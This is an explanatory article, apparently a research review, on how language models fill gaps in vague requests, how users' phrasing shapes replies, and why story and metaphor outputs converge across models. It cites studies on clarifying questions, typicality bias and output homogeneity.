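# How language models interpret vague instructions, and how users' phrasing shapes what they write

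## What a vague request leaves open

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by continuing the text it is given. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat products that run on such models. A person types a request in ordinary language, and the model writes a reply. The prompt is the text the person supplies, whether one message or a whole conversation. No prompt settles everything about the reply. For example, people who ask for a birthday poem seldom say whether it should rhyme, so the model may write either kind. Researchers in linguistics and computer science study how models fill such gaps, and how a user's vocabulary, tone and earlier messages affect the reply.

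Two requests show how much a short prompt can leave out.

| Choice | "Write a story" | "Write something for my father's funeral" |
|---|---|---|
| Form | prose, verse, a script, an exchange of letters | a eulogy, a poem, a prayer, a note for the printed order of service |
| Length | a paragraph or a novel | one minute at a graveside or ten in a church |
| Names | any | the father's, the speaker's, the family's |
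| Setting | any place and period | a religious service, a crematorium, a meal afterwards |
| Tone | comic, bleak, frightening | solemn, grateful, funny, even angry |
| Audience | a child at bedtime, a magazine editor | relatives, old colleagues, or nobody but the writer |
| Facts about the person | none needed | his work, habits and faith, and how he and his child got on |

Any way of filling the middle column yields a story, and a user who only wants entertainment may accept any result. But several gaps in the funeral request, such as the father's name and whether he drove a bus, have correct answers that the prompt doesn't give. A model working from those six words alone can leave blanks, write a text so general that it fits any father, or invent details, which could do real harm if nobody caught them before the service.

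Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made a similar distinction by experiment, though with office and programming tasks rather than writing. They took tasks that AI agents (models that carry out many steps with software tools) could already do, deleted details from the instructions, and ran the agents several times on each version. They classed a missing detail as critical if every run failed, and as one the agents could infer if they reliably succeeded anyway. On one set of tasks, chosen because the models could do them, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every task in at least one of three attempts when given the full instructions. The share it completed fell to 60.5 per cent with one detail deleted and 38.7 per cent with two.

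They also discarded versions in which the deletion had only produced a different task. For example, removing the age range from a request to find all users between 18 and 34 leaves a complete request to find all users. "Write a story" seems rather similar, and whether it lacks anything depends on what the user wanted.

### Ambiguous, underspecified and vague

An ambiguous request has two or more readings. "Write a story about a bat" may call for an animal or for sports equipment. An underspecified request leaves out something the model needs to satisfy the user, even though its words may be clear. "Write something short for my father's funeral", for example, gives no facts about the father. That request also contains a vague word, which is a word with no sharp boundary. A text of 150 words would surely count as "short" and one of 5,000 would not, but nobody can name the word count at which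 a text stops being short.

A phrase that leaves out a detail is easily mistaken for an ambiguous one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who plans to visit "one of my sisters". The hearer can't tell where the speaker is going, but the phrase has only one meaning. Another of its examples is an order of filet mignon, which doesn't specify whether the meat should be cooked or raw. The setting supplies that detail, since raw meat would annoy a customer at a restaurant but not one at a butcher's shop.

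Vagueness can be modelled with probabilities. According to the entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, "tall" can mean "with a height above *t*", where *t* is a threshold that the word leaves open. If *t* is treated as random and follows, for instance, a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a man of 175 cm has about a 16 per cent chance of counting as tall, a man of 180 cm an even chance, and a man of 185 cm about an 84 per cent chance. A request for a "short" text could be modelled the same way, with word counts in place of heights.

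"Warm" is harder, because it is unclear what to measure. A warm eulogy might use first names, dwell on small memories or avoid grand language, and people will weigh these differently. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) call such descriptions "soft" and give the example of "originality" in essays, which might refer to new ideas or to an unusual style or structure. They add that people may be unable to state their criteria beforehand and may discover a distinction only when they see their description applied. This complicates any talk of what the user "really meant". A son may read a draft with a joke in it and learn that he did not want jokes in the eulogy.

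Authors relate ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification in different, sometimes opposite, ways. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, because a vague word has many precise readings that are close together (taller than 185 cm, taller than 186 cm). Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity" for both. One of their examples, "harmful", shows why the two are hard to separate, because it has distinct senses, such as physical and emotional harm, and each sense has unclear boundaries. Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, treats ambiguity and vagueness as kinds of underspecification, since in both cases the hearer needs information that the words do not carry. The taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) likewise counts words with several senses as one source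 of underspecified questions. Pu and colleagues, conversely, treat underspecification as one of two types of ambiguity. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) uses "ambiguity" more broadly still, to include unclear goals and even contradictory answers from the user later in a conversation.

Other work distinguishes the terms and studies only missing information. *QuestBench* (2025) does this for reasoning problems, and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem as underspecified if more than one answer is consistent with everything known so far. For example, if the only clue to a hidden animal is that it can swim, it could be a penguin or a dolphin. This definition is precise, but it assumes a single correct answer, which a request for a story doesn't have. Because papers use the terms differently, a finding about "ambiguous" prompts may concern missing details,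 and one about "underspecified" prompts may concern ambiguous wording. It is therefore safer to go by what the researchers changed in the prompt than by the label they gave it.

Whether a detail is vague or missing can also affect the outcome. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", the agents often made a wrong assumption confidently and went ahead. Deleting the detail sometimes left a gap that the agents could recognise and ask about.

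### How a reply comes about

A model handles text in small pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. In Claude models, one token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then picks one according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process, so each pick affects later ones. For example, if a story opens on a ship, its hero is more likely to be a sailor than a dentist.

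Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. It usually works by raising each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to one. In an invented example, a story has reached the words "The old man's name was", and the model gives three names probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. At a temperature of 1, these stay the same. At 0.5, the first rises to about 66 per cent and the last falls to about 11. At 2, the first is about 42 per cent and the last about 26. Low temperatures therefore make replies more alike, but Anthropic warns that the same input can produce different outputs even at 0.

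Most people who use a chat window never see the temperature setting, and programmers may not be able to change it either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and some values return an error. This makes it harder to repeat an older fixed-temperature experiment on a current model. A single reply is only one sample of what a model might write, so one story about a lighthouse proves little. Researchers have evidence of a habit when lighthouses recur across many replies to the same request.

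The probabilities come from training, which Anthropic divides into two steps. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. After this step alone, it might continue "Write a story" with "using at least five of the words below", as a school worksheet would. Post-training then trains it to answer requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank sample texts and training makes outputs like the higher-ranked ones more probable. Those people's preferences can thus become part of the model's defaults, meaning what it tends to produce when the prompt leaves a choice open.

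Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models' defaults match what a user might want. They drew up 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining computer code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether replies from three models also met the other half. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the replies met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. The share was 70.7 per cent for format requirements, such as a summary at the top, and 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather.

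None of these tasks is personal writing, but the pattern suggests that a model asked for a eulogy may give it a sensible structure by default, though it cannot supply missing facts such as the father's trade. Yang and colleagues attribute the good results on format to post-training. That is plausible but remains an inference, because all three models in the comparison had gone through post-training. Defaults also change between versions of a model. When the prompt did not ask for a reply that was easy to skim, the August 2024 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely to produce one than the May release.

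A model's context is the text it works from when it writes a reply. It includes the user's latest message, the earlier messages and replies in the conversation, and usually a system prompt. UVA Research Computing, a service of the University of Virginia, describes the system prompt as a hidden prompt that sets rules such as tone and role for the whole conversation. Some products also save notes or passages from earlier conversations, called a memory, and add them to the context of a new one. Huang mentions that a chatbot may also have the date and a location worked out from the user's internet address.

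This is still far less than two people share when they talk. Huang asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct "When did we become a unified country?" and the reply was about the United States, although nothing in the question identified "we". More context can change the result. If a woman told a chatbot in March that her father built boats, and the product saved this, a eulogy she requests in June may mention the boats. If another user types the same six words with nothing saved, the model will leave such details out or invent them.

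A user's phrasing affects the reply without retraining the model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute probabilities, and a conversation does not change them. The phrasing changes the text the model continues from, so "hey can u do something for my dads funeral" leads to different probabilities for the next tokens than a request in full, formal sentences. This influence lasts as long as the text stays in the context, and it ends with a new conversation unless a saved memory carries some of it over. Anthropic compares the context to a working memory and distinguishes it from the text the model was trained on. A company may later use stored conversations to train another model, but that separate process does not explain why the tone of a reply changes from one message to the next.

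### Two questions and the evidence for them

The first question is how a model fills the gaps in a vague request, including how varied its choices are, where they come from, and how often they suit the user. The second is how much the user's writing style changes the result. It must have some effect, because different text gives different probabilities, but the size and direction of that effect are uncertain. A slangy request for a eulogy might produce a slangy eulogy, which few mourners would want. It might also produce a worse eulogy, or one that readers couldn't distinguish from eulogies requested in other styles.

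People disagree about how much it matters that models fill gaps in a request without saying so. Yang and colleagues consider it a smaller problem for individuals than for software developers, because an individual needs only one satisfactory reply. Gur-Arieh and colleagues are more worried. They accept that a model must often settle on one reading to be useful, but they fear that people tend to take its polished reply as the answer, where they might have argued with another person's suggestion, and that one system's tendencies affect a great many users at once. They offer an argument rather than measurements, and they had contested terms such as "hate speech" in mind. The two positions are compatible for personal writing, since a daughter may be quite satisfied with a eulogy and never learn that others would have suited her better.

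Several kinds of evidence bear on both questions, and each has limits. Formal theories of interpretation can explain why a gap might be filled in a certain way, but not whether a given model works like that. Sending one prompt many times reveals a model's defaults, but not their cause or whether users mind them. Experiments that change only one word can establish cause and effect, but researchers usually write the prompts. Records of real conversations show how people write to chatbots, but seldom what they wanted. People who write differently also tend to ask for different things, which makes it hard to separate causes. When researchers study people working on their own texts, they can ask them what they want, but usually in small groups and on set tasks. Trials of remedies, such as having the model ask a question first, can show whether a change helps on the tasks tested, but a second model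 often plays the user, and it lacks the personal experience that a real user would draw on.

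## Why models fill gaps as they do

Three explanations have some support, and they are largely compatible because they address different things. The first treats a prompt as a turn in a cooperative conversation and concerns why users leave gaps. The second treats the reply as a guess among several readings and concerns how the wording of a prompt shifts a model's probabilities. The third concerns why the results so often look alike, which it attributes to the tastes of the people who rated replies during training.

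### Cooperative conversation

Paul Grice's theory of conversation, set out in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), starts from the idea that people talking to each other normally assume they share some purpose. Under his Cooperative Principle, speakers should contribute what that purpose requires at that point in the conversation. He sorted more specific maxims into four groups. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more (Quantity), say what is true and supported by adequate evidence (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). Grice compared conversation to practical help. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, and someone mixing a cake doesn't expect to be handed a good book.

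Grice's maxims explain how people convey more than they say. In one of his examples, somebody asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The hearer assumes the remark about prison is relevant and infers what it suggests, perhaps that the friend is easily tempted. Leaving something out can also convey meaning. If a son asks a friend to write something for his father's funeral and mentions nothing unusual, the friend may conclude that the son has an ordinary funeral in mind, since he would have mentioned it if he wanted limericks. It is therefore often right to assume the usual case when a request leaves something out.

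This works only if both people know what they can safely leave out. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) used the term common ground for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people mutually hold, and grounding for the process of adding to it. One person presents an utterance, and the other gives evidence of having understood it, for example by nodding, making a fitting next move or continuing to pay attention. A query is evidence that the listener has not understood yet. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", and she answers no only after he confirms the question. The partners stop when they believe they understand each other well enough for their current purposes.

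Clark and Brennan also argued that people try to keep their joint effort low, not just their own. Making an incomplete request and letting the other person help can take less work overall than composing a perfect one. For example, "Write something for my father's funeral" is a sensible opening if the listener will ask how long the speech should be.

A family friend helping a son write his father's eulogy may hardly need to ask questions. The friend might know the father's name, that he drove a bus, that his two sons have not spoken since Easter and that the crematorium allows ten minutes. The son can leave these things out because he knows the friend knows them. A model has only its context and the general patterns it learned in training. Saved notes can narrow the difference, but *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) distinguishes facts about a user from common ground,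 which requires evidence that both sides understood and accepted something. The notes might record that the father built boats but omit the agreement to leave boats out of the eulogy.

Sometimes the maxims conflict. Grice described speakers who cannot give as much information as the purpose requires without saying things they lack evidence for. A model asked to write a eulogy for a stranger is in much the same position. A cooperative person would probably ask a question or admit to knowing too little. A model that writes the eulogy anyway hides the problem. A fitting reply is normally good evidence of understanding, but a finished eulogy looks fitting whether its details are known or guessed.

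Models may answer vague requests at once, rather than ask a question first, because of how people rate their replies. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues argued in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that ratings of single replies teach a model to maximise the value of its next message, whereas users care about the whole conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that a rater gives a generic eulogy 5 points out of 10 and the question "What was he like?" only 2, because it contains no eulogy. If the user's answer would have led to a eulogy worth 9, the conversation that begins with the question is worth 8, after subtracting 1 for the trouble of answering. The rater never sees that conversation, so the generic eulogy gets the higher rating.

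In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large collection of ratings, more than 6,400 annotators read conversations with several turns but compared only the last replies. When a reply asked the user a question, they could not see how the conversation would have continued.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) tested both the behaviour and this explanation for it. They took 300 conversations between people, 100 each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write its own version, given the conversation up to that point. They then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and plain acknowledgements such as "I see". On average, the model's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than the people's to contain one of these. In the emotional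 support conversations, the model never asked for clarification, though the human supporters did so in only about 3 per cent of their messages.

They then trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and repeated the test during training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, had no detectable effect. During preference training, the model's placement of such moves matched the human speakers' less and less. Their number changed less than their placement, and the finished model asked for clarification about as rarely as before, in under 1 per cent of messages. In a separate group of models that had learned from human feedback, such moves became less frequent and their placement also matched the human speakers' less.

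In the ratings used for Mistral, questions also appeared in a smaller share of the preferred replies (13.8 per cent) than of the rejected ones (18.4 per cent). But GPT-4 produced those ratings, so they are little evidence of whether people are impatient with questions.

A more direct test is to change the ratings. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) scored each clarifying question by the answer it led to after a simulated user replied. Three small models trained this way were 4 to 5 per cent better at answering the question each user had meant. Ratings can evidently affect the behaviour, but it is less certain that they made commercial chatbots answer too quickly. The study also used factual questions with known answers, whereas a request for a eulogy has no single correct answer.

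The evidence about current models is thinner than the literature's confident tone suggests. *Is That Clear?* (2026) still cites the 2023 experiment for the claim that models proceed as if common ground already existed. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) provides some newer support. It paired people with an AI, sometimes without a shared view of the task. Partners without a shared view checked their understanding less often than those with one, although the researchers had expected the opposite. One possible reason is that the AI often failed to clarify even when the person asked it to, which may teach users to stop checking.

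### Inference over readings

A friend who could not ask would have to guess, and would guess better by noticing how the son worded his request. Probability theory gives a simple way to describe this:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible reply, and z is a reading of the prompt, such as "he wants a poem". We get the reply's overall probability by multiplying each reading's probability given the prompt by the reply's probability under that reading, then adding up the results.

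Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Write something for my father's funeral" has a 0.6 probability of meaning a eulogy, 0.3 a poem and 0.1 a notice announcing the funeral. The user then adds "for me to say". People who want a eulogy might add those words half the time, people who want a poem less often, and people who want a notice almost never.

| Reading | Probability before | Chance of adding "for me to say" | Product | Probability after |
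|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eulogy | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 83% |
| Poem | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 17% |
| Notice | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.3% |

The last column shows each product divided by their total, 0.361. The four added words nearly rule out a notice, although the son never mentioned one. They also affect features he may not have considered, such as rhyme. If 80 per cent of poems rhyme, against 2 per cent of eulogies and 1 per cent of notices, the chance of a rhyming reply falls from about 25 per cent to 15.

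The formula holds for any set of readings that covers every possibility without overlap, whatever happens inside the model, so it is no evidence that a model represents readings at all. Researchers can, however, test whether added words shift a model's replies in roughly the way they would shift a sensible reader's guess at the meaning.

Researchers have long used models of this kind for human listeners. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) explains that listeners may consider both what else a speaker could have meant and what else the speaker could have said, so unusual wording suggests an unusual situation. If the son asked for "utterances for the interment of my male parent", a friend might wonder whether he was joking. The researchers used language models as components of larger programs that imitate this reasoning. The language models were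 good at proposing alternative wordings and interpretations but less reliable at judging them by formal criteria. A language model can therefore list plausible readings when a program prompts it to, but it may not weigh them this way when it simply writes a eulogy.

The idea is also hard to test by repeating the request. If the probabilities were 83 and 17 per cent, about 17 in 100 replies should be poems. But *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when the task called for an even spread over several options, tuned models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. In some cases the odds favoured one option by more than a million to one, a gap that no permitted temperature setting could close. A hundred eulogies in a row would therefore show what the model tends to write, but it might still describe a poem as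 a quite likely reading.

A model's interpretation of an instruction can also include what kind of person is writing and what kind of text the words appear in. In training data, text-speak presumably occurs near other informal writing, and "I should be most grateful if you would" near formal letters. So "hey can u do something for my dads funeral" carries information about the writer and the setting as well as the task. The casual phrasing may not indicate what the writer wants to read at the service, but a model that has learned these associations may use them anyway.

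If this is right, tone should matter most when the request is vague. A user who asks for "a five-minute eulogy in plain prose" has specified the form, so slang elsewhere in the message should have little effect on it. The formula does not predict the direction of the effect. Post-training could teach a model to match a casual user's tone or to answer everyone in the same even tone. Either habit would fit the formula, so only experiments can show which is more common.

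A prompt may also provide clues about who is answering. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character. Developers train a model to write the lines of a helpful assistant, but that description leaves open whether the assistant is brisk or tender, or has a sense of humour. On this view, the model fills in the character from patterns in its training data, much as it fills in an unnamed hero in a story. If the conversation supplies some of the clues, a user who writes like a mourner in a Victorian novel may get an assistant with a similar voice.

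Ko and Geiping connect this view with persona drift, a model's movement away from its usual assistant character, which other researchers have measured. Their own experiment, in which models debated controversial topics for 20 turns, gives the view some indirect support. Models paired with copies of themselves settled into distinct manners, but models paired with a different model shifted towards their partner's manner, some much more easily than others. Training seems to fix the character only partly, leaving it open to influence, at least when the other speaker is also a model. However, the view is hard to refute because almost any change of manner can count as filling in the character.

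### A taste for familiar text

A model may nearly always begin a poem with the same image, even when three others would work equally well. Neither cooperation nor inference explains this. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed that it happens partly because raters prefer text that seems familiar, which they called typicality bias. They drew on psychological research suggesting that people like what they have met before and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They also showed mathematically how training could turn a mild preference for familiar text into a strong habit.

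It starts from the reward, the score that preference training gives to a reply y to a prompt x:

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

The first term is how good the reply really is. The second is a bonus for familiarity, where π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the model gave this reply before preference training, and α is the weight that raters put on familiarity. (The original equation has a noise term as well, which depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) Training looks for new probabilities that earn a high average reward, but it also charges a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the old ones. A known result gives the best solution to this problem:

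π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

The sign ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to one. When the reward is put into this equation, the familiarity bonus becomes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is the same as π_ref to the power α/β. It combines with the π_ref already there:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ exp(r_true(x,y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out in the rescaling, leaving only the old probabilities, each raised to the power γ. Any preference for familiar replies makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely replies to likely ones.

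In a hypothetical example, a model has four equally good ways to open a funeral poem, and α is twice β, so γ is 3.

| Opening image | Probability before | Cubed | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty chair | 0.4 | 0.064 | 64% |
| A garden in winter | 0.3 | 0.027 | 27% |
| An old coat | 0.2 | 0.008 | 8% |
| A bus at its last stop | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1% |

The bus now appears in one poem in a hundred instead of one in ten, although nobody thought it was a worse image. The arithmetic is the same as for a temperature of one third, but here it applies to whole replies, and training has built the result into the model's weights. Similar sharpening could affect how a model chooses between readings of an instruction. In the funeral example, cubing the 83 and 17 per cent and rescaling them to total 100 gives about 99 and 1 per cent.

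This account predicts that replies will become less varied during preference training, especially where many answers are equally good, as in poetry, and that the replies that remain will be those the model already favoured. It also suggests that the most likely reply to a different form of request might contain more variety. Verbalized sampling, a technique in which the user asks for several replies with their probabilities, is based on this idea.

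Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in raters using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of replies in which both replies answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then measured how predictable each reply was to two models that had not gone through post-training. The more predictable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65. When a reply's predictability relative to the other reply rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of being preferred rose from about 41 to 59 per cent. In four other datasets, raters preferred the more predictable reply in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

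Raters' preference for predictable text is therefore real but modest, and its cause is less clear. Equally correct responses can still differ in quality, and correctness means very little for a poem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text a model samples to be improbable is often defective, so raters who merely disliked muddled writing would also seem to favour predictable text. GPT-4, rather than people, supplied the ratings in one of the four datasets, and earlier work reviewed in the same paper found that models acting as judges favour text they can easily predict.

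The estimates of α also do not show how strong the sharpening is. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average predictability per token, but their derivation uses the probability of the whole reply. The difference matters for long texts. If β were 0.1, putting 0.57 into the formula would give a γ of 6.7. But if raters respond to the average per token, the effect on a 200-token reply is 200 times smaller, and γ is about 1.03. Even an exponent this close to 1 can matter, because the probabilities of whole texts differ enormously, but an example with γ at 3 only illustrates how the mechanism works.

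Replies can also become less varied without any typicality bias. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer the empty chair to the bus for some other reason, and that the model began with equal probabilities for both. In the standard model of such ratings, the chair's reward is higher by the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the same training formula then favours the chair by about 58 to 1, so ordinary differences in taste can lead to nearly uniform replies. Data preparation may add to this, since *HelpSteer3-Preference* kept only the three annotations for each item that agreed most closely. Zhang and colleagues accept that such causes exist, but argue that typicality bias would remain even if the training method were perfect.

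The timing of the narrowing can help separate its causes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it, as typicality bias would predict. After training, between 40 and 79 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, drew replies that all had the same meaning, though such agreement may be fine in a test of facts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the timing differs between families of models. Some narrow most during supervised fine-tuning, a loss that raters' preferences in the later stage cannot explain. The same paper found that some models give replies that are more varied than the human or other target data they should match, so narrowing is not inevitable. A model's favourite may also have a more specific origin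 than a general taste for the familiar. A search of one open model's post-training data traced a recurring story pattern to a particular set of stories.

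## Sampling the same story request many times

That pattern is a story about a lighthouse keeper, often called Elias. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They sent every model five versions of the request, 1,000 times each. The plainest was "Write a story". The others added "please" or "me", and two of them used "tell" instead of "write". The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 per cent of the stories and "Elias" in 26.5 per cent. Claude gave 56 per cent of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

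To find out what else recurred, they had another model extract first names, places and occupations from every story. They kept the words that at least half of the models had used, then applied a statistical procedure to pick out the most common. This left 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the place "lighthouse", and the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of them appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories.

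That figure is less remarkable than it sounds because the researchers chose words that were common in these same stories. Comparing the stories with other writing is more informative. The table gives the share of stories containing each word and the word's frequency per million words in several kinds of text.

| Word | Share of stories | Generated stories | Novels, 2007–2021 | Fiction on the web | Fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data |
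|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 48.1% | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Elias | 26.5% | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 16.7% | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 13.1% | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| baker | under 7% | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

"Elias" appears about 900 times as often in the generated stories as in the novels. "Baker" appears only eight times as often, a difference few readers would notice.

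If two people each send one of these requests, there is about a one in four chance that both stories will contain a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno say larger models and more complex prompts gave similar results, but they give no figures. They also pooled the five wordings, so we can't tell whether "please" made any difference.

### Searching the training data

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo 3 model, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of the lighthouses. The 11 words were rare in the roughly 3.9 billion pre-training documents, even in those that a classifier had marked as fiction. The post-training data contained 78,958 stories, and only 3,053, under 4 per cent, included any of the 11 words. Most of the 78,958 stories came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Many were fan fiction about Japanese media, video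 games or American cartoons, and some contained adult material.

The words were more common in the data for later stages of training. They appeared in 3.0 per cent of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0 per cent of the preferred stories for preference training, and 10.9 per cent of the stories for a final stage of reinforcement learning, which is still far below 88.3 per cent.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* overstates the evidence when it says this search traced the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno did not train a model without the 3,053 stories to see whether the lighthouses disappeared. The other three companies' training data is not public, so nobody outside those companies can repeat the search on it.

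The search is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that models favour what is typical. Lighthouse keepers called Elias are not typical of novels, the web or even the stories used in post-training. Typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text, is harder to rule out because it concerns how probable a reply is after a given prompt. Hardly any novels are replies to "Write a story", so a few thousand stories written in answer to such requests might affect that probability much more than a library of fiction. Suppose that before preference training 4 per cent of a model's replies to this request are lighthouse stories, and the rest are spread over 96 other kinds at 1 per cent each. Cubing these shares and rescaling them, as with the funeral poems, raises the share of lighthouse stories to 40 per cent.

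That example works only if lighthouse stories start out as the most common single kind. Hamilton and Mimno found no sign of this in the training data, where such stories were scattered across topics and dominated none. They suggest instead that training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the "safest" stories as the most common, but they did not test this. Researchers could compare the two explanations by asking versions of OLMo 3 saved at different points in training for stories and counting the lighthouse stories from each.

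### Do different models give the same answers?

The lighthouse study covers a single, very open request. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range. It gathered 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat and selected 100, including requests for mottos, product descriptions and metaphors. It tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, taking 50 replies from each model to each query. The models sampled at a temperature of 1.0, and only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90 per cent of the probability.

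They used embeddings to compare so many replies. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text so that texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts usually score near 0.

For each model and query, Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity over all pairs of the model's 50 replies. In 79 per cent of cases the average was above 0.8. Replies from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The 50 most similar replies to a query came from about eight different models on average. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

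The paper's best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor about time". A two-dimensional plot of the 1,250 replies shows two main groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputed both this description and the measurements behind the wider claim. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models and had Claude Fable 5 record what each reply compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of replies, sculptors in 18.4, pickpockets in 16.4 and weavers in 13.6. The shares add up to more than 100 because some replies offered several metaphors. They did the same with 2,150 replies from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent of those replies, and weaving, at 3.3 per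 cent, was not the second most common image.

So there was one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. This doesn't make the models look much more inventive, since nine in ten replies used the river. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the rare metaphors matter for a remedy, because a better prompt might bring out alternatives that a model already produces occasionally. However, many of the rare metaphors in their sample came from five models that tended to answer with a list of metaphors. Time was also a favourable example for the original claim, because it was the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, by the measures of variety within a single model.

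Their objection to the similarity scores is more serious. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores only with the similarity between replies to different prompts, which was about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher, because they share a topic and probably a length and style. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they identified different ideas.

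Much of a score of 0.8 thus comes from answering the same prompt, but not all of it. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8. When Jiang and colleagues tested a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2 per cent of all same-prompt pairs did. High scores were therefore two to three times as common as they would be if every pair had different ideas.

The figure of eight models is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The 50 most similar replies would all come from one model if every model wrote in its own distinct way, and from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Eight lies between these, and nobody has worked out how many models to expect if 25 writers differ to an ordinary degree.

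The two papers may disagree less than the dispute suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues quote *Artificial Hivemind* as claiming that the replies "form just two primary clusters". But another version of the paper refers only to two visually prominent regions in the plot, and says that its comparison with unrelated replies is not a matched baseline.

Neither paper shows whether people would give more varied answers. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many people might well make the same comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but excluded them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

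### A comparison with human stories

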